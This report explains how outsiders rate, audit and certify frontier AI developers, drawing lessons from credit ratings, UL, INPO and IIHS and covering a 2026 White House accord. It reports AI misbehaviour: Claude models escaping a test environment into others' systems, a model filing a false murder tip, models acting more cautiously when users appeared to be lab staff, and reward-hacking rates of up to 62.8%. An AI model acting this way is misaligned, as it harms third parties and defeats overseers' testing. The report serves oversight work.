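# Independent rating and certification of AI developers' safety practices

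## What ratings, audits and certificates are, and who issues them for AI

In an independent assessment of an AI developer, an outside body judges how carefully the company builds, tests and releases its models. The result may be a public grade, a confidential report to the board, or a certificate that customers can ask to see. Older industries have long had similar assessments. Agencies rate corporate bonds, and laboratories test electrical goods before shops sell them. The practice is newer in AI, where most of the ratings, audits and laws that shape it date from 2025 and 2026.

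Most of the attention goes to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One worry is that someone could use such a model to attack a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Another is that the model itself will act in ways its makers did not intend, which has already happened. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

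### The basic terms

Larkfield, an imaginary frontier developer, is about to release a new model. The company has published a safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a result crosses a threshold.

An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An outside team might give Larkfield's model a simulated company network and count how often it breaks in. That count describes the model, but it doesn't show whether a manager at Larkfield read the result or had the authority to hold back the release.

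That requires an **audit**, a structured examination in which an outsider uses non-public evidence, such as test logs, internal messages and staff interviews, to check claims or compliance. If the framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, an evaluator would run such a test, while an auditor would find out whether Larkfield ran it, whether it tested the version it released, and what happened next. Audits vary widely in depth, and the AI Assurance Levels, proposed in January 2026, sort them on a four-step scale by how much confidence they can give.

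The **standard** is the set of written criteria that an assessor uses to judge Larkfield. Larkfield's own framework can serve as the standard, but then the auditor checks only whether the company keeps its promises, and a company that promises little passes easily. A standard that outsiders write for all developers avoids this problem, if people can agree on what to include.

**Certification** is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a stated standard, usually for a limited period. A developer has to apply for a certificate and open its files, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer without one failed or never applied. A **rating** is a published grade or score on a scale, and it does not need the developer's consent. A research group could rate a developer that objects, using only what is on the developer's website, but it would have less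 evidence than a certifier.

**Accreditation** applies to assessors, the term used here for outside bodies that rate, audit, evaluate or certify. A higher body checks that an assessor is competent and independent, and approves it for a particular kind of work. Accreditation is a reason to give more weight to the assessor's findings about Larkfield, but it guarantees nothing about Larkfield itself.

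### The information problem

The usual explanation for why Larkfield would want a rating, audit or certificate is that customers cannot see how careful it is. In an invented example, careful testing costs Larkfield $15 million a year, and a rival does none. Customers would pay $100 million a year for a model from a developer they knew to be careful, and $80 million for one from a developer they knew to be careless. Because they cannot tell the two apart, they will pay either company about $90 million if they guess that half of all developers are careful. Larkfield keeps $75 million of that after paying for testing, while the rival keeps all $90 million. Larkfield therefore has a reason to stop testing, and once it does, customers learn to expect carelessness and the price falls to $80 million for everyone.

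If customers had been able to see the difference, Larkfield would have kept $85 million against the rival's $80 million, so its care would have paid for itself. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars.

Insurers are in the same position. An insurer that cannot distinguish careful developers from careless ones has to charge them similar premiums, so developers get no discount for being careful. Governments would like to know which companies they can leave alone. They also have a problem that better-informed customers would not solve. If Larkfield's model breaks into a hospital's network, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who never bought anything from Larkfield. A credible report on Larkfield's practices gives insurers, courts and legislators evidence to act on, though it does not by itself make the company pay for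 that harm.

Developers can easily publish what they do, and they already publish a fair amount, but outsiders cannot always judge safety practices from these disclosures. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because internal testing had found that it fell short of safety standards. That may well reflect careful work, but an outsider could not tell from the announcement how strict the standards were or how narrowly earlier models had met them. Business Standard describes the general difficulty that the developer is both the creator of the technology and its main assessor.

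Customers can't reliably spot careless AI developers by seeing which ones publish nothing about their safety practices, because a careless company can easily claim to test rigorously and readers have no way to check. If lies were easy to catch, customers could treat a company that published nothing as a bad risk. The most careful companies would then publish, and the fairly careful ones would follow to avoid being grouped with the rest, until only the worst stayed quiet. The evidence needed to verify a company's claims is also often unfit for publication. For example, a full record of how testers got a model to break into a network would help people who want to do the same.

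Even an honest company's results can mislead. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they could make a model look more cautious in its developer's own tests than it is with other users, because lab employees do most of that testing. Outside testers can vary the identity they present, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field does not know how to solve the problem.

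### Who does the assessing now

Several kinds of organizations are involved. Campaign and research groups grade companies from the outside, as the Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index. Non-profit and commercial evaluators, such as Transluce, test how models behave. Accredited certification firms, such as the cybersecurity assessor Schellman, check companies against published standards. Industry associations, the best known being the Frontier Model Forum, develop shared practices for their members. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models and study how to make them safer.

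Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of an AI company, although the industry wants to rely heavily on audits. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm that they do. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and a right to publish. Two specialists whom Krywko interviewed objected that evaluators with a desk and a staff badge would soon come to think like employees. Less than three weeks after Amodei's proposal, six companies promised the US government that they would bring in outsiders of some kind.

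### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump and executives of those six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Its name is a little misleading, because it deals with frontier models of the kind that companies already train and sell. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, and an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to adopt it.

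Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg came up with the idea and wrote the draft, though Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape it. The terms of the assessment therefore come largely from Meta, which will itself be assessed.

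The commitments fit on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company undertakes to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems. (Alignment here means, roughly, that a model behaves as its makers intend.)
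2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

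If Larkfield had signed, the third layer would give it a lot of discretion. It could hire an auditor to go through its records or an evaluator to test its controls, and the two would find different faults. Larkfield would also decide what "as intended" means. If it designs its monitoring to catch one break-in attempt in ten, and the monitoring does so, an assessor can truthfully report that it operates as intended. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", and those meetings might eventually produce a standard that no single company controls.

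Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to police themselves." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the text contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors. Business Today's *Trump's AI push* adds that the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and say they are committed either way. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) places the accord in a series of voluntary promises going back to those President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. Some states have gone further, with mandatory safety audits in Illinois and a process for validating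 AI auditors in California.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The signatories accepted some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of the deadlines requires the auditors to finish any work. The order is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to set the standards its controls should meet.

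In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) criticises the third layer on the grounds that the companies promise independent assessments without any definition of who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review. Another might agree a narrow scope that left out its largest risks, get a favourable report, and let customers take it for a general endorsement.

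Desai has a commercial interest here, since Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The gap is still real, and anyone can confirm it by reading one page. Business Standard, which has no such interest, also found no common auditor and no single testing method. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework" and thought it better than companies assessing only themselves. This sounds like review by competitors. Most people would not call a competitor an independent auditor, but the accord contains no definition that would exclude one.

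Desai's remedies warrant more caution than the diagnosis. They include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, published methods and outside checks on the quality of their work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Most of this is ordinary practice in financial auditing. But requirements cost money, and Desai concedes that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers. Specialists also still disagree about what a good AI audit involves, which is a reason to wait before fixing definitions. However, the companies must choose their auditors by the end of December, which weakens the case for waiting.

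### Questions for anyone setting up or judging a scheme

The accord settles that outsiders should look at a developer's controls, and little else. A working scheme needs answers to at least these questions:

1. Which existing arrangement should it copy: credit rating, product testing, peer review within an industry, or some mixture?
2. Is it assessing the model, the company or both, and against which written standard?
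3. Who does the assessing, and who pays them?
4. How much can a grader learn from public documents and questionnaires alone?
5. If an auditor goes inside the company, what must the auditor see, and which employees must be free to talk?
6. Which findings can the assessor publish without giving away secrets or personal data?
7. How far may competitors go in agreeing safety standards together? Crowell & Moring warn that even the regular meetings under the accord may raise antitrust concerns.
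8. Should the law require assessment, license the assessors, or make anyone liable when an assessment turns out to be wrong?
9. How could anyone tell whether developers behave differently because of it?
10. Which risks would stay out of sight even if every assessor did the job well?

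## Choosing a design: how other sectors do it

Someone designing a scheme to assess Larkfield and its rivals could copy a credit rating agency, a product certification laboratory, an industry's own inspection body, or the crash-test programme that American car insurers pay for. All four have operated for decades, so their faults are fairly well known. They differ mostly in how the assessor gets its evidence and what happens to a company that does badly.

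### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA, the best grade, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and so on down to D, for a borrower that has defaulted. Moody's, the other large agency, uses slightly different letters. Plus and minus signs mark finer steps. The most important boundary is just below BBB-, because bonds rated BBB- or higher count as "investment grade" and many funds are allowed to hold little else.

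Most credit ratings are solicited, meaning that the borrower asks for them. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency and gives it its accounts and unpublished material such as forecasts. An analyst meets the managers and proposes a grade, and a committee votes on it. The company can correct factual errors before the agency publishes the rating, and the agency can change the grade at any time afterwards. Agencies also issue unsolicited ratings, which are usually based on public information. Solicited ratings rest on better evidence, but the fee gives the agency a reason to please the borrower.

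Investors demand more interest from a borrower with a poor credit rating, and a downgrade below BBB- can force some of them to sell its debt. Regulation gave ratings part of this influence. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began to let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from agencies that it recognised. Later rules restricted money-market funds to highly rated debt. Borrowers without a good rating from a recognised agency then lost buyers, regardless of what those buyers thought of the agency's judgement. Under a 2006 law, agencies register with the SEC as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The SEC can inspect and penalise them, but it may not dictate how they arrive at their ratings.

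Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to securities built from risky home loans, many of which then lost most of their value. Hadfield and Clark (2023) use the episode as a warning for AI in *Regulatory Markets*, noting that US law deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and that the government did not formally oversee them. This slightly overstates the lack of oversight, since registration began in 2007, but the agencies had already issued most of the bad grades by then. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. Anyone drafting an AI law should probably make sure a grade has a record of accuracy before other rules depend on it, because once they do, companies will pay for a good grade even if nobody believes it.

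### Certification laboratories

UL began in 1894 as a laboratory that tested electrical equipment for fire insurers, and its testing business is now called UL Solutions. It published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. A laboratory can't pass or fail a product until someone has written a standard for what the product must withstand.

A toaster company that wants the UL mark applies to UL, pays the fees and sends samples, which engineers test against the standard for that kind of appliance. If the samples pass, UL licenses the company to put the mark on its toasters. Shoppers see the mark but not the test report.

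A company could pass that test and then switch to cheaper wire, so UL also inspects factories. At the first production inspection, UL compares the products coming off the line with the one it certified and looks closely at the critical components. Later visits are normally unannounced, and their frequency depends on the product (UL Solutions, 2023). UL (2023) instructs the visiting engineer to pick samples at random from goods that carry the mark or soon will. The engineer also checks that the factory has calibrated its test instruments, and may watch the company's own tests. If something doesn't conform, the engineer issues a "variation notice", and a company that fails to correct its faults can lose the mark.

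The law supports this system by requiring certified equipment in some US workplaces, but it leaves the certifying to laboratories. According to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, its rules once required or implied that the certificate came from UL or Factory Mutual. Competitors complained that this lost them business, and OSHA opened the work to any laboratory it recognises. It can also withdraw recognition. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reports one such case, that of Applied Research Laboratories. Competition lets manufacturers choose a laboratory, and some will look for the most lenient one, so it is safe only if OSHA actually removes bad laboratories.

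### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, on top of stricter federal rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This was in their own interest, because another bad accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them.

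Every US nuclear operator belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), still licenses and inspects the plants. According to an NRC report, INPO's budget is about $110 million, most of it from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has. Utility executives sit on INPO's board, so the companies it inspects also control it.

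INPO visits each plant about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, described a typical inspection. The team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined just for that visit. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on the site, and a week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO discouraged checklists because it didn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes. Since 2021 it has adjusted the size of its teams to how well a plant performs, and it monitors operating data between visits.

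INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5. A 1 means excellent, and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as performance at which the margin of nuclear safety is substantially reduced. INPO tells the utility's chief executive the grade privately and does not publish it. As of 2011, its president also gathered all 26 chief executives in a closed room once a year and revealed every site's grade. Anyone with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. About 40% of the grades were 1s, 40 to 50% were 2s, and 10 to 15% were 3s or 4s. No site had received a 5, which triggers a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

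Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, sees INPO's assessments and charges lower premiums for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to improve, but had never done so by 2007.

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant where employees slept on the job. INPO inspectors began to report serious problems there in December 1984, but more than two years of further inspections, meetings and letters failed to solve them. The NRC, the industry's regulator, ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. When the company proposed a restart plan, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The Deepwater Horizon commission treats this as the moment when the industry learned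 how much clout INPO had, but it came only after the NRC had closed the plant.

A regulator might come to rely on an industry body's work instead of doing its own. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In some instances, though, the NRC had not sent out a safety notice after finding that INPO had already alerted the industry.

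Plants did improve. By INPO's figures, the typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. It's hard to say how much INPO contributed, because federal rules also became stricter after 1979 and utilities had their own financial reasons to keep plants running. The inspections also missed things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

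### Crash tests that insurers pay for

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) doesn't need a carmaker's consent to rate its cars. Car insurers fund it because they pay for injuries and wrecked cars, and it buys most of its test cars from dealers. It publishes a rating for each model.

In a crash test that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced in 2012, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with only a quarter of its width, much as if it had clipped a tree. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains how engineers rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. They measure how far the structure pushes into the driver's space, read the instruments inside the dummy, and judge how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. When the test began, about 10% of cars earned a good rating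 and 40% a poor one. By 2023, virtually every car IIHS tested was rated good.

Some manufacturers had made that progress by strengthening only the driver's side, the one IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there. IIHS added a passenger-side rating in 2017.

IIHS has better evidence than any of the other schemes because researchers have also compared its ratings with deaths on the road. Its oldest frontal test crashes 40% of the car's width into a barrier. According to HLDI, a research body affiliated with IIHS, drivers of cars rated good in that test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. When cars with side airbags were struck on the driver's side, drivers of those rated good in the side test were 70% less likely to die than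 drivers of those rated poor.

In the quarter-width test, drivers of cars rated good had only a 12% lower risk of death than drivers of cars rated poor. That is probably an underestimate, because federal crash records don't identify this kind of collision and the researchers had to count all frontal crashes. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that cars rated acceptable did almost as well, with an 11% lower risk than poor cars, but the 5% reduction for marginal cars was not statistically significant. A scale can therefore have more steps than the evidence supports, even when researchers have data on thousands of crashes.

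IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements made in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had not risen. This overstates the tests' effect, since some cars would have improved anyway as airbags spread and federal standards tightened. But insurers paid only about $600 million for the programme over those years. If the tests saved just a tenth of those lives, that comes to about $124,000 per life. Manufacturers' spending on stronger cars would add to the cost, but the US government values a life at roughly $11 million in such calculations, so the total could be many times higher and still be justified.

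### The four designs compared

| Design | Who pays | Access | What the public sees | What happens to a poor performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agency | Usually the borrower | Accounts, forecasts and managers; public information only for most unsolicited ratings | The grade | It pays more to borrow, and some investors may have to sell |
| UL | The manufacturer | Samples, then unannounced visits to the factory | The mark | It must correct faults or lose the mark |
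| INPO | The utilities, through dues | The whole plant, its staff and its operating data | Nothing about individual plants | Other chief executives press it to improve, its insurance costs more, and the NRC can close the plant |
| IIHS | Car insurers | Cars on general sale | A rating for each model | It gets bad publicity and may lose sales |

### Which parts would work for frontier AI

An AI version of IIHS would be the easiest design to start. Anyone can buy access to Larkfield's public models, so a group funded by insurers or a foundation could test them and publish the results without Larkfield's permission. It could not test the models that Larkfield uses only internally, or find out how its managers make decisions. AI testers also have no universally accepted equivalent of the crash barrier and dummy used to test cars. And as Transluce's experiment showed, a model may answer differently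 depending on who the user appears to be, a problem that car crash testers don't face.

The bigger problem is that IIHS could check its ratings only because road crashes are common, and nobody can run that kind of study on a catastrophe that might happen once in 30 years, or never. Published tests would suit frequent harms, such as bad medical advice, much better than the severe ones that frontier safety frameworks mostly cover.

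Safety grades modeled on credit ratings would also be hard to validate. A credit rating agency grades thousands of borrowers and sees enough defaults to learn whether BB bonds default more often than BBB ones. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers and very few disasters, so there is no way to learn whether a developer graded B is more likely to cause one than a developer graded B+. The agencies also did worst with mortgage securities, which were complicated and had a short history, as frontier models are and do. Unsolicited ratings are still worth copying, because a developer can't avoid one by refusing to take part, and so is the practice of changing a grade as soon as the facts change.

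UL's method works because a toaster stays the same after the test, whereas AI products keep changing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, in depth, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the rest automatically.

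Much like a surprise factory visit, an assessor could query Larkfield's public service at random times, from an ordinary account, to check whether the certified safeguards are still running. The missing standard is a harder problem. Until specialists agree on tests, a mark for "safe AI" would mean little, but a mark for something narrower, such as how well a company protects its models from theft, seems realistic.

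INPO looks like the best match, because it was built to prevent rare and terrible accidents. Its inspectors judge working practices and small failures, so they don't need statistics on disasters. There are few frontier developers, as there were few nuclear utilities, and a catastrophe at one would probably lead to harsh rules for the rest. But AI developers compete fiercely for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from Anthropic to inspect OpenAI would learn commercially valuable information.

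The Deepwater Horizon commission had similar doubts about copying INPO for oil drilling. Nuclear plants had fixed sites and a small number of known designs, while drilling companies used varied and changing technology. The companies also worried about exposing secrets to competitors and about antitrust claims. The commission still thought the idea promising, partly because the federal government could make membership a condition of permission to drill. The United States has no federal licence for frontier AI. Without one, an AI institute could criticise or expel a member but couldn't stop it from operating, so Larkfield might tolerate expulsion.

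Private grades also don't help customers who want to know which developers are careful. A sensible first attempt would probably combine inspections inside the company, done by full-time inspectors instead of rivals' employees, with published tests of the models on sale. The tests could begin immediately, but the inspections need some way to make developers take part, which the main proposals for AI try to provide.

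### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to create a market in private regulators. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and have since developed it further. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while standards that industry writes for itself leave political choices to people whom nobody elected. Their scheme divides the work:

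1. The government decides what result it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, develop methods for achieving that result and apply for a licence.
3. AI developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator. They can choose among several, and switch.
4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the developer and can impose fines.
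5. The government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because all of them must meet the government's target to keep their licences. A private regulator would have a much stronger role than UL, because it would have continuing authority over its clients.

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed company for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm). At first, the licensing standard would be a general principle that the testing "warrants high confidence" that attackers could not use the model to help produce certain toxins. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and replace the principle with more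 specific requirements as the science improved.

The market could also be international. In another of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for bias. Some audit the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, similar to juries. Canada licenses all seven, while Japan rejects the panels and the United Arab Emirates rejects the data audits. A company that chose one of the statistical testers could sell in all three countries without the governments having to agree on a common rule.

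Hadfield and Clark acknowledge several risks. If only two or three companies make a given kind of AI, there may be too little work to keep several regulators in business. Regulators might collude with each other, or apply lax standards to win contracts from developers. Governments might also fail to supervise properly, as they did with the credit rating agencies and with Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice after years of underfunded federal oversight. Limits on market share, easy switching between regulators and a credible threat to revoke licences would help, but they concede that no design can make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

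These objections are particularly serious for frontier AI. If six developers were split evenly among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income, which would discourage it from being strict. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, also asks whether start-ups in this business could survive without AI companies buying them. One advantage that Hadfield and Clark claim, that a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, disappears when there are only six companies.

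Some targets are also hard to measure. A government can compare regulators by how many car accidents their clients have, but it can't count the biological attacks that good testing prevented. For risks like these, the expert group would have to judge each regulator's methods directly, which would require much of the technical skill that the government was supposed to lack. The scheme looks more promising for applications with measurable harm, such as self-driving cars or bank lending, than for the most frightening risks from frontier models.

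### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Axios' *Bill spotlight* describes a voluntary alternative proposed by Fathom, an AI safety non-profit. The state would approve private assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers could apply to an IVO for a certificate that they meet a heightened standard of care in some area, such as children's safety. Certified developers would get protection from certain kinds of legal claim. Fathom backed a California bill along these lines, SB 813, which did not become law in 2025, and planned to bring a revised version to several states.

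This design is attractive because no government has to force anyone to take part. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, argues that certified companies would still carry some risk but less than the industry norm. A state could also start without waiting for Congress.

However, the developer's reward comes partly from limiting the claims of people its product harms. Suppose an IVO wrongly certifies Larkfield's chatbot as safe for children, and a child comes to harm. The family might then have a weaker claim than if Larkfield had never applied. The protection would also have value to Larkfield even if the certificate was inaccurate, much as a good credit rating had value to borrowers because the rules required one. And a developer that doesn't expect to lose many lawsuits has little reason to apply, so the offer would attract few of the companies that courts now rarely hold liable.

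The nuclear and car insurers have a better incentive, because they lose money when a plant or a car turns out to be less safe than its grade suggested. An IVO would lose its reputation and perhaps its licence, but it would not pay for the harm unless the law required it to.

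## Deciding what to assess and against which standard

Whichever design a scheme copies, its founders must decide whether the assessor will examine a model's behaviour, a product that uses the model, or the company behind both.

An AI developer's model, products and company practices can merit very different ratings. Suppose a new model from a developer called Larkfield refuses 98% of dangerous requests in a public test, one of the best scores that year. Larkfield then puts the model into a billing assistant for hospitals and lets the assistant open every patient's full record, though it only needs the invoices. With the launch date close, the company also skips the biological-weapons test that it promised in its safety framework to run before each release. The model gets a high score, but the product deserves a low one and the company should fail an audit. Conversely, a careful company might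 discover that its model often cheats, report this openly and restrict what customers can do with it, but the model would still score badly.

Incidents tend to raise questions about both the model and the company. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes one from July 2026, when Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website with a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the tip went to spam and never reached the police. An evaluator would study why the model invented a tip, while an auditor would ask why Anthropic let it practise on live websites. Critics blame many of the year's incidents on security lapses at the companies, and testing models alone can't establish whether they are right.

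### What a behaviour score measures

The security startup Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, one of two public trackers of model behaviour that appeared in early December 2026. It tests models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Part of the tracker measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. This cheating, called "reward hacking", means getting credit for a task without properly doing it, for instance by tampering with the program that checks the work. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs and that models anyone can download did worst overall.

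It's hard to turn these results into a grade for a developer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, while its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Google models also did best at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Results this varied came from one company's models, so they can't directly measure how the company manages risk.

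The other tracker is the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which tests whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, because a model that refused everything would be useless. Refusals of harmful requests count for more.

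The weights given to different measures can decide which model scores higher. In an invented example, model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, B has the higher weighted average, 92 to 89. If it counts four times as much, A leads by 93 to 91. Neither weighting is wrong, but a bank that wants a helpful assistant and a school that worries about its pupils should probably use different ones.

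Artificial Analysis starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. It tests closed models through the developer's service, but runs downloadable models on its own machines without the separate filters that screen for dangerous content. This is realistic, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But the index is then comparing something close to a finished product with a model without its filters, so a low score for a downloadable model doesn't show that its developer trained it carelessly.

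Both trackers are useful to someone choosing a model, but neither covers matters such as how well a developer guards its models against theft. An assessor who wants to cover those matters needs a standard that applies to the company.

### The developer's own safety framework

The most obvious standard is what the company has already promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025. Two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to having an outsider check whether they follow their frameworks. The paper calls this a compliance review and distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep the risks acceptable if the company followed it perfectly.

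Framework promises are often too general to check directly, so the company or a contractor can first break them down into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, a company might promise that its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough to release) will stay accurate after release. The controls might include two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each new release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of these controls.

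Testing only a sample of controls can miss failures. If Larkfield has 40 controls and four of them don't work, a reviewer who tests ten at random has a 30% chance of missing all four. It would make sense to test every control that guards against a catastrophe and sample only the rest.

The reviewer can also use two other methods. One is to grade each promise as written, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. The other is to place each of the company's processes on a five-step maturity scale. For a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, a company on the lowest step makes few forecasts or none, while one on the third step, the usual target, makes them consistently and uses them in its decisions. Homewood and colleagues think this second method probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

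They sort the possible evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company means to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work, and technical evidence from test results, system logs and the models themselves. They then suggest three levels of ambition:

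| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the promises as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
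| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The public gets the overall result; key parties get a summary | The public gets a summary; key parties get detailed results |
| If the company falls short | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

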